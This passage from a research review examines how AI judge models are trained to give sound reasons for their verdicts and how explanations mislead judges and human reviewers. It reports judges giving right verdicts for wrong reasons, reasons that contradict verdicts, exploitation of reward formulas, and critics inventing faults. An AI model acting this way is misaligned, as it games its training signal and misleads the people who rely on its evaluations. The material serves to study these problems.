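Wang and colleagues call this fault "deceptive alignment", a term that usually describes a model hiding its real goals during training. In the example, o3-mini made a good choice and gave weak reasons for it, which doesn't involve hiding anything.

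### How rationale consistency works

To measure the fault, Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer3, a public set of human preferences with written explanations. They took 250 examples each from general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 split the explanations into single points, merged duplicates and dropped vague remarks. The researchers kept examples with three to seven points, averaging 4.4.

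The judge lists its reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. A second model, the matching model, compares each of the judge's reasons with each expert point and scores the match from 0 to 1. A vague reason such as "B has a better plot" scores 0. A program then pairs reasons with points so that the total score is as high as possible, using each reason and each point at most once:

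rationale consistency = average over all examples of (total score of the best pairing / number of expert points)

If the experts made four points and the judge fully matched one and partly matched another, for half credit, its score for that example would be 1.5 / 4, or 0.375. Each reason can be paired only once, so a judge can't earn credit several times for one broad remark. Every judge also had to give the same number of reasons, so none could raise its score by listing more.

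The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4 for rationale consistency. Models with more accurate verdicts generally recovered more of the experts' reasons, with some large exceptions. o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, yet its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash fell well behind Gemini 3 Pro in the same way. The test predates most models released in 2026, which may do better.

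Two checks support the measure. In the first, the researchers replaced the matching model, Qwen3 Plus, with DeepSeek-R1, and the judges' scores barely changed (R² = 0.983). This shows that the two models match reasons similarly, but not that people would match them the same way. In the second, the researchers used 207 creative-writing examples with reasons from different annotators, and the ranking of the judges was similar (rank correlation 0.85).

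### Multiplying the verdict by the reasons

Wang and colleagues then put the experts' points into the reward for reinforcement learning. Their reward for reasons is average precision, a measure from search engines that favours lists with the relevant results near the top:

average precision = (1/n) · Σₖ (matches among the first k reasons / k)

Here n is the number of expert points, and the sum covers only the positions k at which the judge's reason matches a point. Suppose the experts made four points and the judge's first, third and fourth reasons each match one. Average precision is (1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 4, or about 0.60. If the judge had put its three matching reasons first, average precision would be 0.75.

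The final reward is this number if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A judge that picks the right response but writes an empty critique now gets no reward.

The researchers trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO on HelpSteer3, once with the verdict reward and once with the combined one. Nothing else differed between the runs. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
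|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | Verdict | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | Verdict × reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | Verdict | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | Verdict × reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

This is good evidence that training on reasons can improve verdicts. The larger model's gains are 3 and 7 points in the paper's text, but 2.2 and 6.3 in its figures. On JudgeBench, 6.3 points is 22 of the 350 pairs, and eight of those are among the 42 coding pairs. The combined reward also gives the judge far more information per example, because a checklist of faults contains more than a single-letter verdict, and some of the gain may come simply from that.

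Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. Rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 was 25% before training, 21% after training with the verdict reward and 37% with the combined reward. On the creative-writing examples, the three figures were 24%, 17% and 25%, so the combined reward prevented the decline but hardly improved on the untrained model. Much of the gain on HelpSteer3 probably comes from learning what that dataset's annotators tend to point out.

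The researchers also had DeepSeek-R1 label faults in individual reasons. The share that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% under the verdict reward, and fell to 0.05% under the combined one. The rise is more informative than the fall, because the combined reward was bound to discourage such praise. The researchers had told GPT-5 to keep only problems when splitting the experts' explanations, so praise could seldom match a point on the checklist.

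In another experiment, the model was rewarded only for its reasons, and it gave verdicts that contradicted them. A judge can therefore learn to write the reasons experts would write without basing its verdict on them. Multiplying the reward for the reasons by the reward for the verdict removes the visible contradictions, but it doesn't show that the verdict is based on the reasons.

### Having a model write the reference reasons

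This method needs a human explanation for every training example, but most preference datasets contain only labels. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to write the missing explanations. For HelpSteer3, Gemini combined the comments of three human reviewers into one explanation. For the other datasets, it received the correct label and explained why the preferred response was better.

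A checking model extracts the decisive factors from the reference explanation and checks whether the judge's critique names them. The judge earns a reward of 1 if its verdict is correct and its critique passes this check, and 0 otherwise. GPT-OSS-120B did the checking during training because Gemini was too expensive to run throughout.

The paper illustrates the fault with a message from someone who froze during a presentation. One reply is sympathetic, and the other is clinical and tells the person to practise more. A judge correctly picks the sympathetic reply, but its stated reason is that the reply has bullet points. Lai and colleagues measure the fault as the share of correct verdicts whose critique fails the check.

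The table shows results for Qwen3 14B. Each cell gives the accuracy of the verdicts, followed by the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons.

| Benchmark | Before training | Verdict reward | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1%, 40.0% | 75.5%, 46.9% | 76.3%, 29.2% |
| RewardBench 2 (as pairs) | 87.9%, 20.1% | 88.1%, 29.0% | 92.0%, 14.6% |
| PPE Preference | 65.2%, 36.9% | 65.7%, 45.7% | 65.7%, 26.9% |

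A different research team, using a different reward and reinforcement-learning algorithm, also found that training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The pattern was weaker in the 8-billion-parameter model, where the share of wrong reasons rose slightly on two benchmarks and fell slightly on the third. Rewarding the reasons lowered that share for both models on every benchmark. It had much less effect on accuracy, which changed by less than a point compared with the verdict reward in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, the larger model gained 3.9 points on RewardBench 2.

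Some of the synthetic reference explanations may give the kind of superficial reason that the method is supposed to discourage. When Gemini has to justify a label and no material difference exists, it is instructed to explain how minor factors such as tone or formatting justify the preference. Gemini will also defend a wrong label, and the judge will earn a reward for agreeing with that defence.

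### Predicting how well a critique would match a person's

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, kept human critiques as the standard. Their method, RM-NLHF, extracts the main arguments from the human's critique and the judge's, then measures their overlap with an F1 score, which combines the share of the human's arguments that the judge made and the share of the judge's arguments that the human made. A correct verdict earns a reward of 1, plus a bonus if the F1 score is above 0.5.

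They first checked whether a model could grade critiques without a human critique to compare them with. On 49 critiques they had labelled themselves, GPT-5 mini judged 49% correctly when asked directly whether a critique was sound, and 86% when it instead measured overlap with the main human arguments. With the same change, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 73% to 92%. The sample is tiny, but the differences are large, and they explain why these projects put so much effort into obtaining reference reasons. At 86% accuracy, about one in seven of the labels used for training is still wrong.

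HelpSteer3 supplied the human critiques. The rest of the 164,000 training pairs had only labels, so Wang and colleagues trained another model, called MetaRM, to predict the reward from the question, the two responses and the judge's critique. They tried two simpler designs, and both did worse:

- Giving the bonus only on the pairs with human critiques lowered accuracy below that of a judge trained on verdicts alone. They blame conflicting signals, since the same kind of critique earned a bonus on one item and none on the next.
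- Training MetaRM once and then leaving it unchanged worked at first, but its predictions became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed during training. They solved this by updating MetaRM at every step.

The full method made each training step 26% longer for a 7-billion-parameter judge. The reported gain from the bonus is 3.2 points, from 61.6% to 64.8%, but the 64.8% average leaves out one of the seven benchmarks. Over all seven, accuracy rose by about 1.9 points, from 61.6% to 63.4%, and it improved on every benchmark.

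In their critiques, judges trained with the bonus used "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, while judges trained on verdicts alone used "comprehensive" and "clear" more often. The judges trained with the bonus also used 4,436 different verbs and adjectives, compared with 1,633 for the others. These differences are encouraging, but a more varied vocabulary doesn't show that the criticisms are correct.

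### Writing a checklist for each pair

*EnGRICH* describes a third way to stretch a small number of human critiques. Its training set has 60,000 pairs, and only 12,000 of them come with human critiques. A helper model called MetaCritic reads the question and both responses and writes a checklist of one to five points that a good critique should make. A second part of MetaCritic compares the judge's critique with the checklist and marks each point as matched, missing or wrong. The score is called Keypoint-F1:

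Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Here m is the number of points matched, u the number missing and e the number the critique gets wrong. For the two answers to the lamp question, an invented checklist might have four points:

1. Response 1 treats the two percentages as equal amounts.
2. Response 2 gives the right price.
3. Response 1 never states the price after the cut.
4. Response 2 shows no working.

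Suppose the critique includes the first two points, omits the third, and wrongly states that response 2 shows its working. Keypoint-F1 is 4 / (4 + 1 + 2) = 4/7, or about 0.57. If the critique had not mentioned the working, the score would have been 4/6, or about 0.67, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission. A correct verdict earns 1 plus half of Keypoint-F1, or 1.29 here, and a wrong verdict earns 0.

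When every judgment in a group is wrong, GRPO alone gives no training signal, so *EnGRICH* also uses the checklist to guide a new attempt. It picks one of the failed critiques and shows the judge the checklist, noting which points the critique missed or got wrong. The judge then writes a new critique and verdict without being told the right answer. If the new verdict is correct, the new judgment replaces the old one in the group.

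MetaCritic first learns to write checklists from examples that a larger model, Qwen3.7-Max, derived from the human critiques. It then continues training alongside the judge. On the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, a new checklist earns more reward if it ranks the judge's critiques in the same order as the human-derived checklist does. On the other 48,000 pairs, it only has to score critiques with correct verdicts above critiques with wrong ones. For most of the data, then, a critique that reaches the correct verdict for the wrong reasons again counts as good. Only the initial training and the 12,000 pairs tie the checklists to human critiques.

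The table compares this method with others on the same two base models. The figures are average accuracy in per cent over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Verdict reward | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Verdict × reasons | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

EnGRICH scored about three points higher than the verdict reward for both models, and it led on all seven benchmarks. The smaller model gained most on benchmarks of instruction following (56.2% to 62.6%) and writing quality (56.1% to 61.2%), and least on RM-Bench (73.8% to 75.1%).

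The two earlier rewards for reasons did no better than the verdict reward here, apart from a gain of 0.3 points for RM-NLHF on the smaller model. Their own papers report much more favourable results. The difference is partly due to a shortage of data. The method that multiplies verdicts by reasons needs a human explanation for every item, so it trained on only 12,000 of the 60,000 pairs. Matching the verdict reward with a fifth of the data was a good result. RM-NLHF did not have this limitation. Developers of a new method also have less reason to tune the old ones carefully, and nobody has yet compared all these rewards independently.

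The ablations on Gemma show which parts matter. The second column averages the seven published scores. The third gives the proportion of correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 for which GPT-5.5 judged that too few of the critique's main arguments also appeared in the human critique.

| Version | Average accuracy | Correct verdicts with poor critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.3% | 17.1% |
| No guided revision | 69.3% | 19.9% |
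| No bonus for reasons | 68.2% | 25.8% |
| No checklists for pairs with only labels | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Checklist writer frozen after initial training | 66.7% | 23.0% |

As expected, the bonus does most to improve the critiques. More surprisingly, a frozen checklist writer (last row) left the judge less accurate than the plain verdict reward did (67.4%). Checklists learned from human critiques on HelpSteer3 apparently didn't suit the other datasets until MetaCritic had trained on those datasets' labels. The judge also gained nothing over the verdict reward when it got checklists only for the pairs with human critiques. This fits the failure that Wang and colleagues saw when they gave their bonus on only part of the data. A small set of human critiques helps with these methods only if what is learned from it can be applied to the rest of the training set, and that step has to rely on labels.

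The researchers also varied the number of human critiques from none to 12,000 while keeping all 60,000 labels. Benchmark accuracy, critique quality and the correctness of the checklists all improved with more human critiques. The part of MetaCritic that marks points as matched, missing or wrong barely improved, so comparing a critique with a checklist seems to be much easier to learn than writing the checklist.

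### Whether human reasons are a fair standard

All these methods rate a critique by how well it agrees with a reference explanation. But people don't write down everything they notice, so a judge gets no credit for finding a real fault that the experts didn't mention.

An example from HelpSteer3 shows this. A user claims that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted that Margaret Thatcher had hypnotised him, and one response guesses that the user means Geoffrey Howe. A human reviewer remarked that Hurd's first name was really Douglas, but GPT-5 dropped the remark as extraneous when it made the checklist. When GPT-5 later acted as the judge, it objected that the response had brought in Howe when the name pointed to Douglas Hurd. The objection was sensible, since Hurd did serve in Thatcher's cabinet, but it matched nothing on the checklist and so received no credit. Under average precision it would also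 have lowered the score, because an unmatched reason reduces the value of every match below it.

Human reasons can also depend on one reading of an ambiguous request. The experts faulted the first set of advertisements for Tips because it broke a limit of 100 characters, but the user wrote only "count limit 100". If the user meant words, the set complies, because its four advertisements total about 65 words. A judge that read the limit as 100 words would lose a point for a defensible interpretation.

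A rationale consistency of 0.4 is also hard to interpret, because Wang and colleagues don't report how many of one expert's reasons a second expert would recover. If people scored 0.5 against each other, a judge at 0.4 would be nearly as good as a person. The creative-writing set suggests that the human figure would be well below 1. Three people annotated each of 350 examples, and the researchers discarded 143 because the annotators disagreed.

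Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a valid alternative reason could fail their check, but they argue that this seldom happens because the strongest models rarely fail. On HelpSteer3, GPT-5 with reasoning gave wrong reasons for only 11.7% of its correct verdicts, and Gemini 3 Pro for 5.6%. This argument is weakened because Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations and graded the critiques. Its own low rate is therefore close to meaningless, and other strong models may pass because they explain preferences in a similar way. Lai and colleagues compared its grading with human grading on 53 critiques and found an F1 score of 0.90. This supports the grading, but Gemini's own grades suggest that roughly 60% of the critiques were sound, in which case a grader that approved every critique would have scored about 0.75. The comparison also did not test whether the reference explanations were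 right.

Estimates of how often judges give wrong reasons depend heavily on the standard used. On HelpSteer3, Lai and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave wrong reasons for 12% of its correct verdicts. In their RM-NLHF experiments, Wang and colleagues compared the same model's critiques directly with human ones and found a rate of 26%. By the stricter test of rationale consistency, even the best models miss more than half of the experts' points. These figures are useful for comparing judges by the same standard, but none reliably estimates how often judges are right for the wrong reasons.

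The scores also differ in how they treat long critiques. Under average precision, an extra reason at the end of the list raises the reward if it matches and has no effect if it doesn't, and Wang and colleagues set no limit on the number of reasons during training. Keypoint-F1 penalises a false statement only when it concerns a point on the checklist, so a critique could match every point, add five invented faults about other things and still get a perfect score. The F1 score in RM-NLHF does penalise the judge for main arguments that match none of the human ones. The researchers chose F1 partly because the judge tended to exploit a reward based only on the share of human arguments it recovered. In practice, the critiques in *EnGRICH* were about as long as those from the other methods, so padding doesn't explain its results.

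### Testing a critique by using it

A critique can be checked without a reference explanation by using it to revise the response and seeing whether the response improves. Under this test, a critique can get credit for a valid reason that no expert thought of, but not for polish alone. CompassJudger-2 and RISE-Judge both give accurate verdicts, but CompassJudger-2's critiques passed this test and RISE-Judge's mostly failed it.

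Such tests are easy to confuse with tests of how well a judge selects answers. In *EnGRICH*, each judge picked two of eight sampled answers and wrote a critique of them, and the model that had written the answers then combined the two into a final one. The answers improved most with the EnGRICH judge. But the researchers compared the result with a single direct answer, so the improvement includes the benefit of choosing from eight attempts. A judge that chose better answers would also have produced a larger improvement, even if its critique was useless.

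Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by having the RM-NLHF judge select the answers in both conditions, so that only the critiques differed. Gemini 2.5 Pro revised the answers and was told to change only what the critique called for. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The first row gives the score without revision for the answers the RM-NLHF judge picked as the best of eight.

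| Final answer | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Best of eight, unrevised | 67.6 | 86.0 |
| Revised with critiques from the verdict-only judge | 67.0 | 82.3 |
| Revised with critiques from the RM-NLHF judge | 68.4 | 87.2 |

Critiques from RM-NLHF, the judge trained on reasons, were clearly more useful than those from the judge trained only on verdicts. In programming, the difference was eight problems out of 164. But compared with leaving the best answer unrevised, RM-NLHF's critiques added only about a point, and the verdict-only judge's critiques lowered the score. On a newer version of ArenaHard, revision raised the score from 4.6% to 6.6% with the verdict-only judge's critiques and to 7.0% with RM-NLHF's.

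Even this comparison lacks a condition in which Gemini 2.5 Pro revises the same answers without a critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro is far stronger than the 7-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers, and despite its instructions, it may have corrected mistakes that the critique never mentioned. Without that condition, the researchers can't tell how much the critiques contributed.

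## How explanations sway the models and people who read them

The lamp answer "Forty euros again, because the rise cancels the cut" gives the judge a wrong answer and a reason to believe it. If the judge accepts that reason, it might write, "The response is correct, since equal percentages cancel." A developer who reads that critique then also gets a wrong conclusion and a reason to believe it.

An explanation attached to a response almost always defends it, so a persuasive one leads a judge to accept responses it should reject. A judge's critique can also attack the response, so a persuasive critique can make a reader reject good work. In the experiments below, model readers mostly see explanations attached to candidate responses, while people mostly see a model's comments on someone else's work. Both kinds of text can mislead even when they are faithful, because the reasons that really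 produced a wrong verdict can still convince a reader.

### Changing only the explanation

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how explanations attached to candidate answers affect 14 multimodal judges, which take images as well as text. The main test has 180 questions about medical scans, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini got 84 right and 96 wrong. Each judge saw the image, the question and the answer, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct".

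The judges then assessed the same answers again, this time with an explanation of 80 to 100 words. For a plain justification, GPT-5.4 mini received the image, the question and the answer, and had to explain why this was the answer. According to one justification, Pakistan's line is lowest at the right-hand end of a chart and Ethiopia's is just above it, so Ethiopia has the second-lowest income. This reads like an observation, but readers can't tell whether it is accurate without looking at the chart.

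The table shows the average rejection rates. The last two rows are controls.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning written together with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Text written to persuade | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Generic text | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Explanation of a different item | 74.5% | 54.0% |

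The judges caught far fewer wrong answers when given a plain justification. Text that GPT-5.4 mini wrote specifically to persuade did not mislead them any more than a plain justification did.

Adding a plausible explanation led judges to accept 36% to 39% of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when no explanation was given. Adding generic text led them to accept 10%, which gives an idea of how often verdicts change for other reasons.

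Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Gemma 3 27B's accuracy rose by 1.7 to 6.7 points even though the share of wrong answers it rejected fell by 8.3 to 10.4 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that explanations improved this judge.

### Discriminability and the decision criterion

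Signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study perception, separates two things that accuracy combines. Discriminability (d′) is how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones. The decision criterion (c) is how strong the evidence must be for the judge to accept an answer.

Imagine that a judge privately rates how correct each answer looks. The ratings of wrong answers form a bell curve centred on −d′/2, and those of right answers form one centred on +d′/2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The judge rejects every answer whose rating falls below c. If W is the share of wrong answers it rejects and R is the share of right answers it rejects, then:

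z(W) = c + d′/2

z(R) = c − d′/2

The function z turns a share into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share below it, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. Subtracting the second line from the first gives d′, and averaging the two gives c:

d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = [z(W) + z(R)] / 2

If d′ is 0, the judge can't tell right from wrong. If c is 0, it leans neither way, and if c is negative, it leans towards accepting.

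Without explanations, the average rejection rates were 42.4% and 23.3%. Their z values are −0.192 and −0.729, so d′ is about 0.54 and c is about −0.46. With plain justifications, the rates fell to 29.7% and 12.6%. Their z values are −0.533 and −1.146, so d′ is about 0.61 and c is about −0.84.

The explanations barely changed the judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The judges were already too lenient, and the explanations made them much more willing to accept answers. Both values of d′ are low. On equal numbers of right and wrong answers, an unbiased judge would be correct about 61% of the time at a d′ of 0.54 and 62% at 0.61.

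Cai and colleagues calculated both measures for each judge and then averaged them across judges. On average, plain justifications changed d′ by +0.04 (95% interval −0.16 to +0.26) and c by −0.39 (95% interval −0.50 to −0.29). The interval for d′ includes zero, so explanations may have slightly helped or hurt discrimination without the experiment detecting it. The method also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, and a pair of rejection rates isn't enough to confirm that.

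### The controls and the two exceptions

Having more text to read does not by itself make judges accept more. The generic control text praises the "spatial arrangement" and "salient features" of the image without mentioning anything specific. It made the judges slightly stricter, with an average change in c of +0.08, perhaps partly because it ends by expressing only moderate confidence.

The other control paired each answer with an explanation from a different question of the same kind. All 14 judges became stricter, by 0.95 on average, and they rejected more than half of the correct answers. The prompt had asked them only whether the final answer was correct according to the image, so an irrelevant explanation shouldn't have counted against it. The judges evidently used how well the explanation matched the answer as a substitute for how well the answer matched the image.

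Two judges didn't become more lenient when shown explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without explanations and 67.7% with plain justifications. Its criterion moved by about the same small amount (+0.11 or +0.12) whether the text supported the answer or was generic, so the content of the explanations had little effect. GPT-5.6 Luna's rejection rate for wrong answers rose from 28.1% to 38.5%, while it rejected fewer right ones, and its d′ rose by 0.50. Luna may have learned from the explanations, but its d′ also rose by 0.29 with generic text, which contains nothing to learn from. On a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, Luna did accept more wrong answers when they came with explanations.

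Gemini 3.1 Pro's resistance may come from reasoning. Cai and colleagues set every commercial judge to its lowest available reasoning level. That meant no reasoning for the GPT models, "minimal" for the other Gemini models, and "low" for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini 3.1 Pro probably had the most opportunity to examine the image before answering. They didn't repeat the test at higher settings.

Knowing the answer helps a judge reject wrong answers, but persuasive explanations can still sway it. On a second set of 70 easy questions, GPT-5.4 mini gave wrong answers on purpose. The judges could answer 93% of these questions themselves. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers when no explanation was given and 77% when the explanation was persuasive. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly by itself, but its rejection rate fell by 6.2 percentage points when it saw the explanations.

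Most real responses combine the answer and the argument for it, as in the lamp example. When Cai and colleagues merged the two into one response, explanations raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.20 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 when they kept the two separate. Asking judges to reason before the verdict or to use a numerical scale didn't remove the effect either.

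Instructions protected some judges more than others. Telling ten of the judges to be conservative about accepting answers raised their rejections of wrong answers by 25% compared with explanations alone. The rejection rate rose by 22.7 points for Gemma 3 12B but fell by 1.0 point for InternVL3.5 8B. This instruction changes a judge's threshold for accepting answers but gives it no new way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Telling the judges to work out their own answer first raised rejections by 13%. That was a weak test of solving first, because the prompt allowed only a single letter as output, and judges without built-in reasoning had nowhere to work through the problem.

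### Judges that see how the author reasoned

The images may have made the task harder for these judges, since models are often better with text. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) reports a similar comparison with text alone. Qwen3 8B answered factual and mathematical questions, 500 from each of four datasets. Ten judges decided whether each answer was correct, first from the answer alone and then with Qwen's reasoning. Here too, the explanation came from the model that wrote the response. The judges gave their verdicts directly, without writing critiques.

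The factual questions included 500 from the Natural Questions dataset, and Qwen answered only 116 of those correctly. The table gives results for four judges. The first figure in each cell is for the answer alone, and the second is for the answer with the reasoning. The last two columns are calculated from the others using the formulas above.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted (of 384) | Right answers rejected (of 116) | Accuracy | d′ | c |
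|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 191 → 329 | 18 → 5 | 58.2% → 33.2% | 1.02 → 0.65 | −0.50 → −1.39 |
| GPT-4o | 117 → 110 | 13 → 20 | 74.0% → 74.0% | 1.73 → 1.51 | −0.35 → −0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 173 → 90 | 10 → 29 | 63.4% → 76.2% | 1.49 → 1.40 | −0.62 → 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 110 → 29 | 11 → 51 | 75.8% → 84.0% | 1.88 → 1.59 | −0.37 → 0.64 |

The small judge showed the same pattern as most of the image judges, but more strongly. After reading the reasoning, it accepted 86% of the wrong answers. Tu and colleagues suggest that reasoning can mislead because it stays coherent after an early mistake. In one case, Qwen had to name a woman in a Green Day music video. It placed the song on the wrong album, then gave a consistent account of a fan who took part in the filming, and gave the wrong name with some confidence.

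DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more accurate, but the table suggests that they became stricter without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Being stricter raises accuracy here because 77% of the answers are wrong. A judge that rejected every answer would have scored 76.8%, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3.1 did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly rejected 51 of the 116 right answers after reading the reasoning behind them, compared with 11 before. With so few right answers in the set, the small drops in d′ could be chance, but there is no evidence that it rose. Tu and colleagues instead take the gains in accuracy as a sign that strong judges can use reasoning as evidence.

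On easy questions, the same arithmetic misleads in the opposite direction, because accepting more answers raises a judge's accuracy even if it gets no better at telling right from wrong. Qwen correctly answered 94% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When Qwen3 8B judged those answers, seeing the reasoning raised its accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6%. But it then accepted 99% of all answers, including 26 of the 30 wrong ones, up from 12 without the reasoning. A judge that accepted everything would have scored 94.0%. Reading the working may well have improved its judgment too, as one would expect in mathematics, but 30 wrong answers are too few to show it.

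In a further experiment, Tu and colleagues kept the answers the same and added four true but irrelevant sentences to the reasoning, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. With these sentences at the start, GPT-4o accepted 18.4% of the answers, down from 48.6%, although 44.8% were right. With them at the end, it accepted 39.2%. Qwen3 8B's acceptance rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0% with the sentences at the start and 86.0% with them at the end. Making more of the sentences false had no consistent further effect. The judges detected the odd text and rejected more answers because of it, as they had with explanations that belonged to other images.

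They also report that every judge accepted more answers when DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model than Qwen3 8B, wrote the reasoning. They think that its polished errors fooled the strong judges too. This is plausible, but a stronger model also gives more right answers, so some of the extra acceptances may have been correct.

### Asking a model whether the reasons are correct

If explanations can mislead a judge model, a developer might want a second model to check them first. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) shows how much this check depends on the question the second model is given. The explanations in the study tell people why a system of fixed rules turned down a request, such as one for public housing or student aid. They aren't written by judge models or attached to candidate answers, but they resemble critiques because they give reasons for a decision.

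Three judge models each rated 2,800 of these explanations on whether the stated reasons were correct, and gave 84% to 89% of them a 4 or 5 out of 5. Most of the explanations did cite a true reason, so the high ratings don't prove that the judges were fooled. More worryingly, the ratings hardly depended on whether an explanation cited a true reason. An explanation that does should nearly always get a higher rating than one that doesn't, but with these judges it did so only about 54% to 56% of the time (counting ties as half), when chance would give 50%.

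Arunkumar got much better results by instead asking the judges whether acting on an explanation would change the decision. One family in the study had too many assets to qualify for public housing and also owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough for a refusal. The explanation was true but mentioned only the assets, so a family that acted on it would have been refused again. With the new question, GPT-6 Luna ranked a useful explanation above a useless one 97% of the time, Gemma 4 31B did so 92% of the time, and Qwen3.8 27B only 67%.

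The corresponding question about a critique would be whether the response would deserve a better score if its author fixed the faults the critique names. The figures for denied requests may not carry over to critiques, because those decisions follow exact rules and a program can compute the right answer. But a model seems inclined to approve when asked a vague question about correctness, while answering a question about consequences requires it to work something out.

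### Critiques that people read

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI ran the first large experiments on how real critiques affect human readers, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained language models to point out flaws in summaries. People who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead them. Some of the flaws the models named were not real, but readers could check each one against the source text.

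Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, described CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of computer code, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. On code with natural mistakes, reviewers preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than the paid reviewers did. It also invented bugs. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so they filtered out some of its false claims, but not all.

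Both projects study critiques that point out faults in a response. The main danger of such critiques is an invented fault, which can waste a reviewer's time or lead the reviewer to reject a sound program. Counting the flaws people find doesn't measure this harm. To measure it, researchers also need to give readers responses with no flaws and count how many they accept.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers check factual claims. Some used search results, and others read ChatGPT's verdict on the claim with an explanation. Such an explanation is similar to a judge's critique, except that it assesses a claim instead of a candidate response. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the readers of explanations were faster. But people tended to follow the explanation even when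 it was wrong, which researchers call overreliance.

They also had ChatGPT write one explanation of why the claim was true and another of why it was false, and showed readers both. This reduced overreliance, presumably because readers can't accept two explanations that contradict each other. But they still did no better overall than readers who used search results. A drawback of showing both sides is that one explanation always argues for the wrong conclusion, even when ChatGPT by itself would have been right.

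All three studies used models that are now several generations old. A newer critic probably makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes may be harder to notice, so it isn't clear how a reader's error rate would change.

### People who review a model's decisions

A model can influence people without giving reasons. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 paid annotators that tested suggested labels without critiques. The experiment was preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to their hypotheses in advance. The annotators read quotations from community discussions and decided which themes applied. The main set had 200 quotations about vaccination and the pandemic in New York, with 20 possible labels. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

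One group of annotators worked without help, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4. The majority in the unaided group agreed with 40% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 81% to 87% in the groups that saw the suggestions, depending on how the screen presented them. People were still swayed when told that the suggestions came from an AI. Seeing suggestions didn't make annotators faster, though part of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators who saw suggestions also reported more confidence in their answers.

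Several labels can reasonably apply to the same quotation, so nobody can say which suggestions were wrong. People scanning a list of 20 labels may miss some that apply, and a suggestion can remind them. Annotators applied one label, for people who based their vaccination decision on data, to 4 quotations without suggestions and to 19 with them. GPT-4 may have found 15 cases that people had overlooked, or its suggestions may have led them to accept 15 doubtful ones. Showing some annotators deliberately wrong suggestions would have helped to settle the question, but Schroeder and colleagues did not do this.

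Whatever the explanation, the effect on measurement is serious. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, although GPT-4's own labels were identical in both cases. A judge model's score would be inflated in the same way if the people who write its reference labels saw its verdicts first, and a convincing critique beside each verdict could make the inflation worse. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, call this the "Rubber-Stamp Effect" and list it among the ways that evaluation with language models goes wrong.

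Tiredness may add to the problem. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated several language models' answers to tasks from a range of disciplines, over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted wrong answers that were well written. They also blurred the criteria they were supposed to apply, such as correctness and relevance. They were reading answers rather than critiques, but the result suggests that the extra detail in a long critique makes it safer only if the reader has the time and energy to check it.

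### A test that separates informing from persuading

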